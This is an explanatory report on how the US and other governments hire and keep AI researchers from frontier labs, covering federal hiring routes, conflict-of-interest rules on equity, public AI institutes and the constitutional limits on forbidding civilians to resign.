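# Government employment of AI researchers and the legal means of keeping them

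## What does it mean for a government to hold technical staff?

Most expertise in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is in private industry, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes it as concentrated in a handful of companies. The leading ones are frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These labs pay far more than a civil service can, and they can hire back the people a government recruits from them. A government that employs AI researchers therefore has to decide how far it will go to keep them, and the law offers several quite different means.

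Suppose a researcher leaves a frontier lab for a government programme that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and a year later her old employer offers her a job. The government could refuse to let her resign. It could let her go but require her to repay money, such as the cost of her training or a signing bonus. It could bar her from working for that company, or for any company whose models she tested. It could let her take the job but forbid her to use or disclose what she learned in government. Or it could let her work for anyone she likes, as long as she does not go abroad.

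| Restriction | Usual form | Kind of law it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| She may not resign | Compulsory service | Military law, or a wartime or emergency labour statute |
| She may resign but must pay | Repayment bond: an agreement to pay money back on leaving early | Contract law, sometimes under a statute on government service |
| She may resign but not join certain employers | Non-compete or post-employment restriction | Contract law for the former, mostly public-ethics statutes for the latter |
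| She may join them but not use what she learned | Secrecy duty | Classification and official-secrets law, trade-secret law, confidentiality agreements |
| She may not leave the country | Exit control | Passport, border and national-security law |

Each of these restrictions leaves her free in other respects. If she pays off a repayment bond, she can join the lab immediately and take everything she knows with her. If she is barred from resigning, she can still talk to former colleagues unless she is also under a secrecy duty. An exit control can apply to someone who has never worked for the state.

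### Why people matter as well as weights and chips

A state could take over much of a frontier lab without holding any of its staff. Chips and data centres are property, and a model's weights, the numerical values that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, are files that anyone with access can copy. What the staff know is harder to take. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that a competing lab can use reallocated chips at once but has more trouble with algorithmic improvements that depend on another lab's model design. On this account, the competing lab cannot take tacit knowledge at all, because it is know-how that a person carries and cannot fully write down or hand over.

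jhallard's explanation is that nobody has a settled recipe for a frontier model. Researchers choose some training settings on instinct and bet that trends from small experiments will continue at larger scale. Sometimes a run succeeds for reasons nobody can explain, and sometimes an ordinary-looking run disappoints and staff have to take it apart to find out why. Long experience of this counts for a great deal, and few people have it. jhallard guesses that a researcher at the 99th percentile may earn fifty times as much as one at the 75th. These people also move easily, since California's lack of non-competes, contract terms that bar a person from working for a competitor for a time after leaving, lets them change labs at will.

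The same essay gives a reason to doubt how much know-how any one researcher holds. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but jhallard, writing after February 2026, judged that it had still not caught back up with the top US labs. If much of the know-how belongs to a team that has learned to work together, a government that keeps one member may keep less of it than it expects.

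Other valuable knowledge is easy to pass on. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists about how the United States might run a state-backed effort to build AI far more capable than humans at every task. Current and former frontier-lab researchers, whom they don't name, generally told them that some individual algorithmic insights could let a rival train models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. Harris and Harris also give a public example, writing that three conceptually simple techniques raised the Chinese company DeepSeek's computing efficiency more than tenfold.

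The difference matters for law. A government benefits from know-how that nobody can write down only while the researcher works there, and works well. When she leaves, she takes with her any insight she can explain in ten minutes, and employing her for another year does little to protect it if she discusses it outside work.

### Five motives, and the restriction each calls for

A state-run AI project demands the most from staff because it needs the same people for years. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop AI that matches or exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. A service obligation, which is a duty to remain in a job for a fixed period, fits that need. The government could back it with a repayment bond or, at the extreme, a ban on resigning.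 Bonds may have little effect on core researchers. jhallard writes that a surprising fraction of them already have fortunes in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and someone that rich can repay the bond and leave.

Crisis response calls for almost the reverse. *Building AI surge capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, Institute for Law & AI, 2025) examines how the US government could bring in outside experts within days or weeks, for example after the theft of a frontier model or during an AI-assisted cyberattack. It finds that even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. Its most comprehensive proposal is a reserve corps of experts who already hold security clearances. They would serve short stints as special government employees (temporary federal appointees expected to serve no more than 130 days in a year, under lighter ethics rules) and then return to their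 ordinary jobs.

Such a reserve needs people who will come when called, and rules that make leaving hard would deter them. The paper already counts post-service restrictions, which can interfere with a person's work long after a brief appointment, among the barriers to recruitment. It also argues that the people with the most current expertise work at the technological frontier, mostly outside government. If so, an expert whom the state kept for years would slowly lose the knowledge she was hired for.

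When the aim is to protect secrets, the best fit is a secrecy duty combined with control over who sees sensitive material. For a project whose products could be as dangerous as weapons of mass destruction, Harris and Harris write that such control would involve inquiries into family and travel, continuous monitoring of communications, and inspection of personal phones and laptops. One senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at frontier labs were born abroad, so a project that excluded people simply by nationality would lose much of its talent. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* offers the alternative of vetting people according to risk. US arms-export rules are a model for this, because they permit some transfers of technical data to foreign nationals after screening for substantive contacts with certain countries.

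According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic then suspended access for all customers. The directive kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models, but it did not stop them from resigning, joining a competitor or returning home.

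A government also needs evaluators who are impartial towards the companies they examine. If the researcher in the example hopes to return to her old lab, she has a reason to go easy on its models, and shares in the company would give her another. Forbidding her to resign would not remove either reason. A government could instead bar her from later working for the companies she assessed and require her to sell her shares in them. Both measures would make recruitment harder, and the surge-capacity paper names stock holdings as a steep barrier to hiring from industry. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests recruiting the board that would oversee a state project from bodies outside the labs, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the non-profit evaluator METR. That would avoid much of the problem of staff returning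 to their old labs, but the pool of candidates is smaller.

Finally, a state may want to keep researchers from working for its rivals, whether or not they ever work for the government. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek required certain employees to hand in their passports, and that local officials called headhunters who approached its staff and told them to stop. Exit controls and bans on joining foreign employers serve this aim directly. A secrecy duty serves it only in part, because a rival can still hire the researcher for her general skill. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US executive branch could easily use existing powers to stop a whole company from leaving, since a company that wanted to escape US leverage would have to take its chips, money and employees with it. That argument does not establish whether the government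 may stop an individual employee from leaving the country.

### Staff in proposals for nationalisation and a central project

Most writing on state control of frontier AI concerns companies, models and computing power, and mentions employees only in passing. The subject entered public debate in early 2026, when Pentagon officials in a dispute with Anthropic threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for directing industry. According to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (The Cairo Review, June 2026), the United States is more likely to increase its control in stages than to seize a lab outright. The stages run from reporting requirements, through government permission for some training runs and releases, to classified development in secure facilities. Outright takeover remains an option in a crisis. On this path, staff would need security clearances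 and do classified work long before any ban on quitting.

According to the essay, Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can, but a nationalised lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Chinese policy documents accordingly stress pay reform and movement between companies and research institutes, aims that are hard to reconcile with passport controls.

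Harris and Harris expect many of the best researchers to join an American project willingly, despite surveillance and remote sites, because these researchers regard the work as a calling. Researchers who fail the security check are a harder case, because they would still have their knowledge after being excluded. Harris and Harris write that a project would have to decide what to do with such people. They mention "executive authorities and other tools", but redact the details from the published text. They also suggest that an executive order should authorise labs to hire and dismiss employees on the basis of background checks, to avoid wrongful-termination lawsuits.

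Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a central project is likely or desirable. While discussing where to find independent board members, she remarks that many or even most lab employees "may have been drafted into the project itself", but she does not explain there what power would be used to draft them. The Defense Production Act powers she cites concern contracts and the distribution of materials, services and facilities, and she notes that people dispute how far even those extend.

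Her safety proposals also depend on staff who feel able to object. Under them, any technical employee could halt a training run that seemed dangerous, and staff could raise objections with their superiors through a formal channel that protected them from retaliation. It is hard to see how this would work with conscripted staff. Employees who are free to resign can do so as a last resort if managers ignore their warnings, and a ban on resignation would remove that option when the project most needs candour.

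The most direct statement about keeping researchers comes from jhallard, who claims that the people doing the low-level work at a frontier lab "can't be compelled to stay, or be compelled to try their best". jhallard expressly offers no legal analysis and claims no qualification to map the government's powers, so the first half of the claim is unsupported as a statement of law. It also fits poorly with the essay's working assumption that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the rules. If Congress can change the law, whether someone can be compelled to stay depends on constitutional limits, which the essay leaves to others.

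The second half is more convincing because it concerns what managers can observe. jhallard imagines a lab under government pressure in which staff work late less often, communicate more formally, and write documents to protect themselves instead of taking initiative. They finish a compelled piece of work, but it takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four important people leave within a month, and the reorganisation slows everyone else. The essay offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible because an official can check attendance far more easily than tell whether a researcher has stopped pursuing her best ideas.

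jhallard adds that this bargaining power may not last. Frontier labs are trying to automate their own research, and a lab that depended on 15 executives instead of 200 irreplaceable researchers would be easier for a government to control. Nobody knows how quickly that will happen, or whether the judgement of the last few dozen people will prove impossible to automate. A patient government might simply wait, and would then have little need to hold researchers at all.

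No democratic government appears to have adopted a scheme that combines employment and exit restrictions for AI staff. The evidence is weaker for democracies other than the United States, where it is only that no such scheme appears in the literature on nationalisation and AI staffing. The closest US policy is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June. He ordered agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities, and gave officials 120 days to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. The public text contains no bar on resigning, on later employers or on travel, but Trump also ordered a classified annex. He told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend, but the public text has no equivalent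 provision for the people who understand those systems.

Even the reserve lacks appropriations and the statutory authority to outlast a change of administration, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* The group wants Congress to charter its own reserve and to pay for graduate study in AI in return for a period of government service. That obligation would bind students who had agreed to it in advance, but researchers already at the frontier labs would be as free to move as before.

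## How can governments hire researchers from AI companies?

A government normally has to offer a researcher at a frontier lab a job she will accept, and US statutes and regulations limit what federal agencies can offer. Agencies fill most civilian posts through open competition and pay people on a fixed scale. They rely on exceptions to appoint specialists faster, for a shorter time or at higher pay. In its November 2025 report on surge capacity, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) identified three exceptions as promising for AI experts: Schedule A appointments, expert and consultant appointments, and assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). Agencies can combine some of these with the other arrangements in the table.

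| Route | Who qualifies | How long | Pay | Main limit for lab staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule A appointment | People suited to posts that agencies need not fill by ordinary competition | Varies by category; up to four years for fellowships | Usually the federal scale, which stops just under $200,000 | The lab cannot share the cost |
| Expert or consultant appointment | People with recognised specialist knowledge | Up to a year, renewable once, or occasional days | Usually no more than a little over $600 a day | No work that regular staff already do |
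| IPA assignment | Staff of universities, state and local governments, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Two years, extendable by two | The agency and the home employer agree who pays what | For-profit companies cannot take part |
| Special government employee | Temporary appointees | No more than 130 days in a year | Depends on the appointment; may be unpaid | Rules on financial interests still apply |
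| Contractor | Companies or individuals who win a contract | The length of the contract | The contractor decides | Cannot take decisions reserved for officials |
| Critical-position pay | Holders of posts that need extremely high expertise | While the post keeps its designation | Up to about $250,000, or more if the president approves | At most 800 posts across government |
| US Tech Force | Mainly early-career technologists | Two years | About $130,000 to $195,000 | Not designed for senior researchers |

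### What each route allows

Schedule A is a list in federal regulations of jobs for which ordinary competitive examination is impractical. It is the most flexible of the three routes LawAI favours for hiring a lab researcher, because the researcher can do the same work as permanent staff. But the agency must pay the researcher's whole salary, and LawAI expects this to deter both agencies and candidates because public pay is so far below private pay.

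Agencies can also appoint someone from a private company as an expert or consultant. Because these appointees may not do regular employees' work, an agency that already has a small model evaluation team may be unable to use a consultant to enlarge it, although an agency with no evaluators can bring one in. These appointments are better suited to getting advice on a specific problem than to adding staff in a crisis.

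Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a person keeps her job at her home institution while she works for a federal agency, and the agency can reimburse some or all of her salary. A university professor can therefore work in Washington for two years without giving up her post, but an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic can't, because the act excludes for-profit companies. Joining a non-profit for a few weeks wouldn't get around this, since the rules require at least 90 days in a career position with the lending institution. LawAI suggests that Congress could open the scheme to private employers of AI security experts, with safeguards against undue influence. The safeguards would be important because a lab could otherwise end up paying the person who tests its models.

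"Special government employee" is a legal status, so an agency still needs a way to appoint the person, such as the expert and consultant authority. The status matters mainly for ethics law. It allows a researcher to keep her lab salary while she works for the government part of the year.

The federal pay scale does not apply to contractors. LawAI recommends writing crisis-response clauses into future contracts and keeping some experts on retainer, in what it calls "zero-hour" arrangements. It also favours umbrella contracts with several companies, which take a long time to set up but let an agency issue individual orders quickly. Procurement law requires officials to keep certain decisions for themselves and generally bars an agency from supervising a contractor's staff as if they were its own employees.

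Critical-position pay raises the salary limit by about a quarter for a post that the agency fills by other means. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human-resources agency, approves it in consultation with the White House budget office. The higher limit may help to recruit an experienced engineer, but a salary of $250,000 would still be a pay cut of more than 97% for someone with a $10 million package of the kind Meta offered leading researchers.

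The pay ceilings help explain why LawAI recommends surge capacity over large-scale permanent recruitment. It argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would be too expensive, and probably impossible under existing authorities. That argument is strongest for people who could earn lab salaries. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, disputes that pay alone keeps experienced technologists out of government. According to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*, she told a conference in November 2026 that about 11,000 technologists had expressed interest in public service through her organisation, and that many candidates take other jobs while agencies are still processing them. However, expressing interest is not a commitment to apply, and the figure covers technologists of every kind.

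### Delays, clearances and citizenship

Even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, according to the surge-capacity report, and a security clearance can take longer. LawAI says a Secret clearance usually takes several months. Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, which agencies restrict to people approved for a particular programme, can take from six months to more than a year. A researcher might therefore wait about a year after accepting a post to see the most sensitive material, and by then some of what she knew about the newest models would be out of date.

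LawAI notes that clearance standards on past drug use may disqualify or discourage people from places such as Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common. It proposes shorter look-back periods or more waivers for people who pose little risk. It also recommends that agencies use interim clearances more widely and accept one another's checks instead of repeating them.

Faster processing would not help most researchers who lack US citizenship, since only citizens can get a full clearance. In rare cases, agencies can give a non-citizen with unusual and urgently needed skills a limited access authorisation, which goes no higher than Secret. Citizenship rules also restrict hiring for unclassified work. Executive-branch rules generally reserve competitive civil-service posts for citizens, and the annual spending laws restrict the use of federal money to pay non-citizens, with some exceptions.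 Schedule A posts are somewhat more open to non-citizens because they are outside the competitive service, but the spending laws still apply.

No good public figure seems to exist for how many researchers this excludes. Harris and Harris heard an estimate that well over half of frontier-lab researchers were born abroad, but that includes people who have since become US citizens and can apply for clearance, so the share who are ineligible must be lower.

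### Why company shares are an obstacle

Most lab researchers receive part of their pay as equity. Suppose the researcher from the earlier example owns $2 million of vested shares, which she can keep if she leaves. She also has $3 million of unvested stock units, which the lab will convert into shares over the next three years if she stays. An agency offers her $190,000 a year to test frontier models.

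Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for an executive-branch employee to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" in which she knows she has a financial interest. The term covers contracts, investigations, and rules aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies. The statute treats some others' interests as hers, including those of her spouse, her minor children, any organisation that employs her, and anyone with whom she is negotiating or has arranged a future job. A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison.

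If she resigns from the lab, the unvested units will normally lapse. That costs her $3 million, or nearly sixteen years of the government salary, before any ethics rule applies. She still has the $2 million of vested shares, and an official evaluation that could delay a model's release may well affect their value. Section 208 then leaves her three options:

- She can stay out of every matter that would affect the lab. If the agency hired her to evaluate the leading models, little of the job may remain.
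- She can ask for a written waiver. The official who appoints her would have to find that the interest is too small to be likely to affect her integrity, which is hard to say of $2 million. There is also an automatic exemption for small holdings, but it covers publicly traded shares only.
- She can sell. A private company may restrict sales of its shares, so this can take time or need the company's consent. Regular employees can defer capital gains tax if the government certifies that they had to sell and they reinvest in approved assets. Special government employees cannot.

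Even if a researcher sells her shares in the lab she worked for, executive-branch ethics rules generally keep her out of matters in which the lab is a party, such as a contract or a formal investigation, for a year after she leaves it, unless her agency authorises her to take part. An agency short of people who understand that lab's models has an obvious reason to grant the authorisation, though critics could understandably object.

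Her old employer might offer to reduce the loss by putting her on leave and letting her units keep vesting. She would then have a job to return to, so under section 208 the lab's interests would count as her own even if she sold every share. Section 209 also forbids anyone outside government to pay a federal employee for her government work, and forbids her to accept the money. It exempts a former employer's genuine benefit plans, including stock-bonus plans. She can argue that her units are ordinary benefits if the lab applies the same vesting terms to everyone on leave, but special terms for people who join the government would make the vesting look much more like a supplement to her public salary.

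The lab could also give her the $3 million before she starts. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court considered payments Boeing had made to employees leaving for government posts, and held that section 209 does not apply to payments made before the recipient enters government. But under the ethics rules, a special payment of more than $10,000 from a former employer that knows she is joining the government generally bars her from working on matters involving that employer for two years. She would also have $5 million of shares to sell instead of $2 million.

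If a researcher serves as a special government employee, section 209 does not apply, so her lab can go on paying her salary and vesting her units while she works for the government for up to 130 days a year. Section 208 still applies, and LawAI points out that few people will sell shares for a brief appointment. She can therefore most easily help with problems that do not affect her company, such as a flaw in a military system that another supplier built. She will have far more trouble advising on an incident at her own lab, where her knowledge would be most useful.

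Both sections cover only officers and employees of the government, so they do not apply to a contractor's employee. Procurement rules on conflicts of interest apply to the contractor instead. This makes contracting attractive to people with large shareholdings, but it leaves the government with less protection under criminal law against a biased evaluator.

### The US Tech Force

The largest recent recruitment scheme, the US Tech Force, avoids many of these problems by recruiting different people. OPM launched it in December 2025 to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies for two years. Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) describes the scheme's main targets as early-career software engineers and data scientists, along with some engineering managers on leave from private companies. The managers' situation is the closest to that of a researcher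 with unvested equity. Most early-career recruits will have far smaller holdings, and some will have none.

FutureParty, a newsletter, reported a salary range of $130,000 to $195,000, which roughly matches the upper part of the ordinary federal scale. Recruits need no particular degree and take a technical assessment instead. The scheme was large by recent standards. LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that the previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people between October 2023 and October 2024, and that the US Digital Corps, a similar fellowship, had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort.

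Recruits started work later than OPM had hoped. Its director, Scott Kupor, had suggested that the first cohort might be in place by the end of March 2026, but the first recruit started only in May, about five months after the launch. That is well within the range LawAI found for expedited hiring. In late May, the scheme had hired about 200 people, of whom about 10 had started, according to FedScoop (2026). By mid-November about 500 were at work, according to Kupor in FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. Officials blamed the delay on lengthy onboarding, and one also blamed the preference federal hiring law gives military veterans.

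Those 500 recruits are also far fewer than the people who left. The administration's downsizing in 2025 pushed almost 20,000 technology employees out of government, according to Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). One research and analytics group at the tax service told federal auditors that it had lost 63 people who worked on AI at least part of the time. Tech Force may replace some of the lost general engineering capacity, but there is little sign that it has hired many people who know how to train a frontier model. The public hiring figures do not count them separately.

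OPM has since extended the idea to particular departments, launching War Force with the Pentagon in July 2026 to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, machine learning, automation and data systems (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). These are civilian posts, unlike the commissions the armed forces have offered some technologists. Later that month, OPM told all agencies to include dedicated AI hiring plans in their 2027 staffing plans and set a target for at least a third of outside hires to be early in their careers (MeriTalk, *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*).

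### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

The reserve that Trump ordered on 5 June 2026 is closer to what LawAI had proposed, and could in principle include senior lab staff. His memorandum covers it in one sentence, which directs the director of OPM, in coordination with the Secretary of Homeland Security, to "initiate efforts to establish" a reserve of "non-governmental AI talent" to support federal work on AI and national security "as needed". The director must also consult the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and several White House offices.

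The public text does not set a length of service, a rate of pay or a procedure for calling people up. It also does not specify whether members would become federal employees, whether they would hold clearances in advance, or whether their companies would have to release them and take them back. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the members are "top non-governmental experts" and describes the memorandum as "establishing" the reserve. But the order itself only requires officials to begin the effort within 120 days, a period that ended on 3 October 2026. OPM could have met that deadline with internal planning, and there appears to have been no public launch since.

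LawAI's proposed corps of pre-cleared experts would fill most of the gaps. Its reservists would train together regularly and have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The corps could sit in the White House, the Energy Department, Homeland Security or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards. Granting security clearances in advance would remove the longest delay, but it would not help non-citizens. A reservist who owned shares in her AI company would still have to stay out of matters affecting it unless she obtained a waiver.

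Companies might also be unwilling to lend people. As LawAI observes, the crisis that makes an expert valuable to the government is likely to make her valuable to her employer too. After a theft of model weights, for example, the lab that lost them would want to keep its own security researchers.

### The public AI institutes

Some governments also employ AI specialists continuously, in institutes that test models. The US government recently renamed its institute, which is part of NIST, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, the institute receives $10 million a year. That would pay 50 people $200,000 each, with nothing left for benefits, computing or travel.

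Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and left within a week. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House removed him after it realised where he had worked. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned after three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the administration gave no reason for Fall's departure. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has been acting director since.

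The Burns case shows a risk that no hiring authority addresses. A researcher can give up her unvested equity and sell her shares to satisfy the ethics rules, then lose the job because of her former employer's quarrel with the president, and she may not be able to recover the equity. One case involving a director does not show that junior evaluators face the same risk, but anyone considering an offer from the institute would know about it.

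Other staff have left too, though AP gives no number. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. AP later said that the administration had asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office, and that the institute had stopped publishing its research. Some observers told AP that being closer to the president could bring the institute more money and prominence, while critics feared political pressure on its findings.

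Congress may establish the institute in law. In June, the House science committee advanced a bill that would do so and authorise the institute's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The law would make the institute harder to abolish, but whether it would make the jobs more secure or better paid depends on the money that Congress later provides.

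Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times the budget by AP's comparison, or roughly $80 million a year. It also has more freedom over pay. In 2025 its job advertisements offered technical staff up to about £145,000 in total (somewhat less than $200,000 at that year's exchange rates), made up of an ordinary civil-service salary and a special allowance. The British institute's advantage is therefore more in how many people it can afford than in how much it pays each of them.

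The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, has less room to negotiate. When it began hiring technical specialists in 2024, it took them on as contract agents, temporary staff whose pay follows EU-wide scales. Applicants had to be citizens of an EU country, which excluded British and American researchers. Neither the AI Office nor the British institute appears to publish staff turnover, so it is unclear whether Europe keeps its evaluators longer than the United States does.

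### Which routes carry a duty to stay

The two-year term of a Tech Force appointment is how long the government plans to employ someone, not a service obligation. It does not in itself prevent her from resigning after six months, and the same is true of Schedule A and consultant appointments. Kupor has been open about expecting people to leave. In WTOP News' *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026), he said that recruits who wanted to return to the private sector after two years would get help doing so. Apple, Google Public Sector and Nvidia have promised to consider them for jobs, though TechInformed reports that the companies made no firm commitment to hire.

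Kupor has also said that he wants technical talent to be "resident in government long-term", in Fox Business' *Inside the Trump administration's AI 'Tech Force' designed to modernize the government*. The two aims can coexist if enough recruits stay or if new cohorts keep arriving. Tech Force is too new for anyone to have finished a two-year term, so there is no evidence yet on whether enough recruits will stay.

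Under the IPA, a federal employee whom an agency sends to a university or non-profit must agree to work in the civil service afterwards for as long as the assignment lasted. If she breaks the agreement, she may have to repay the government for the costs of the assignment, excluding her salary. A professor who comes into government under the act has no such obligation.

New recruits can take on smaller obligations by accepting certain benefits. If an agency pays a recruit's moving expenses, the recruit usually has to agree to stay in government service for twelve months. Recruitment bonuses also come with service agreements. OPM's guidance for 2027 encourages agencies to hire from the CyberAICorps scholarship programme, whose graduates must work in government for a period in return for their funding. These terms mostly affect people near the start of their careers, for whom the sums are large.

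Contractors' staff owe their duties to the contractor. An agency can require the contractor to keep named specialists on a project and penalise it for replacing them, but the agency has no employment contract with the specialists. The published order on the Strategic Reserve creates no duty to answer a call. Under that text, an AI expert in the reserve could decline because of work at her lab, whereas a military reservist must report when ordered.

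## Can a government forbid a civilian to resign?

Ordinarily, the US government cannot forbid a civilian employee to resign. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, she is "free to resign at any time" and chooses her own leaving date. The rule covers government-owned corporations as well as departments, so a researcher would probably keep this freedom if the government turned her lab into such a corporation. An agency cannot refuse a resignation even if it needs the employee in a pandemic, according to OPM's *May an agency deny an employee the right to resign or retire*.

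Because this is only a regulation, the executive branch could rewrite it. Two older rules are stronger obstacles to holding researchers against their will: courts do not order people to work, and the US Constitution forbids involuntary servitude.

### Why courts refuse to order someone to work

When a seller backs out of a house sale, a court may order specific performance, which requires the seller to complete the sale instead of paying damages. Courts do not make such orders against employees. The classic English case is *Lumley v Wagner* (1852). Johanna Wagner, a German soprano, had agreed to sing for three months at Benjamin Lumley's London theatre and nowhere else, but a rival theatre then offered her more money. The Lord Chancellor accepted that he had no power to make her sing for Lumley, but he forbade her to sing for the rival.

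An order that bars someone from working for other employers can come close to compulsion when that person has one rare skill. In 1936 an English judge barred the actress Bette Davis from making films for anyone but Warner Brothers, reasoning that she could earn a living in some other way. The Court of Appeal was more sceptical in *Warren v Mendy* (1989), a dispute over a boxer's manager, and held that judges should refuse a ban that would in practice force someone back to work. American courts also tend to refuse a ban that would leave an employee with no other reasonable way to earn a living. An AI researcher barred from every frontier lab could still teach or write ordinary software, so a court might not regard a short ban as compulsion.

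In Britain, the main rule is section 236 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, which bars courts from compelling an employee to work, or to attend a workplace, by ordering specific performance or forbidding a breach of contract. It protects civil servants as well as private employees. However, it limits only courts, and Parliament could pass an Act making resignation an offence.

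Section 240 of the same Act already makes it a crime to break a contract of service wilfully and maliciously, knowing or having reason to believe that this will probably endanger life, cause serious injury or expose valuable property to destruction or serious damage. The maximum prison term is three months. An engineer who walked out in the middle of a dangerous test might conceivably be guilty, but one who worked out her notice would not be, because she would not have broken her contract.

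### The Thirteenth Amendment

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1865, abolished slavery and involuntary servitude "except as a punishment for crime". It binds private employers as well as governments. Much of the case law on quitting comes from Southern states, where landowners used debt and criminal law to keep farm workers, most of them Black, from leaving.

In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), Alonzo Bailey had agreed to work on a farm for a year at $12 a month, taken $15 in advance, and left after little more than a month. Alabama made it a crime to take an advance with intent to defraud the employer, and a jury could infer that intent merely because a worker had left without repaying. State rules of evidence prevented Bailey from testifying about his intent. He faced 136 days of hard labour in place of a $30 fine and costs.

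The Supreme Court struck down the law. It held that a state may make a worker pay damages for breaking a labour contract, but may not use criminal punishment to make him perform it, even if he signed it freely, as Bailey had. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that a criminal penalty only adds to the motive that damages already give a worker to keep his promise. The majority distinguished the two because a worker who owes damages can still leave.

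In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law much like Alabama's, even though the defendant had pleaded guilty. James Pollock had taken a $5 advance and failed to do the work, and the judge gave him a choice between a $100 fine and 60 days in jail. Florida argued that the law's presumption about intent had not been needed because Pollock had admitted the offence. The Court replied that the presumption might itself have induced him to plead guilty. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a worker's defence against bad pay, hours or treatment is generally "the right to change employers". His reasoning also applies to well-paid researchers, because their managers would have less reason to listen to them if they could not leave.

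The Court defined the forbidden pressure more precisely in *United States v. Kozminski* (1988). Prosecutors had charged the owners of a Michigan dairy farm with holding two men with intellectual disabilities in servitude. The men worked seven days a week, often for 17 hours a day, and eventually without pay. The Court held that, for criminal prosecutions, involuntary servitude means work forced by physical restraint or injury, by legal coercion, or by threats of any of these, and that psychological pressure alone is not enough. Congress responded in 2000 by creating a broader offence of forced labour, which also covers labour obtained by threats of serious financial or reputational harm.

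*Kozminski* also matters for the many researchers who are not US citizens, because the Court noted that threatening an immigrant with deportation could count as legal coercion. An official who told a foreign researcher that she would have to leave the country if she quit could therefore create a constitutional problem, even if no law forbade her to resign. The ordinary rule that a work visa depends on having a job is different, because it applies whichever employer she leaves and she can usually look for another sponsor.

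The Court has also accepted some compulsory work:

- **Sailors.** In *Robertson v. Baldwin* (1897), four merchant seamen had left their ship in Oregon before their contracts ended. The authorities arrested them, held them until the ship was ready and put them back on board. The Court upheld this, partly because the men had agreed to serve and partly because maritime law had punished deserters for centuries. Congress later abolished imprisonment for desertion by merchant seamen.
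- **Civic duties.** In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), Florida required able-bodied men aged 21 to 45 to spend six days a year working on the roads, provide a substitute or pay $3. Jake Butler did none of these and received a 30-day jail sentence. The Court held that the Amendment did not abolish duties that people owe the state, such as jury and militia service.
- **Military service.** In the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918), men who had refused to register for the First World War draft argued that it was involuntary servitude. The Court rejected the argument, treating military service as a duty of citizenship.

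### Would a law against quitting fit an exception?

Suppose Congress made it a crime for a researcher with a Top Secret clearance to leave a state AI project within five years of joining. The government could not defend the law on the ground that she had agreed to serve, since Bailey had agreed too. A threat of prosecution is plainly legal coercion under *Kozminski*. The government would therefore need one of the exceptions.

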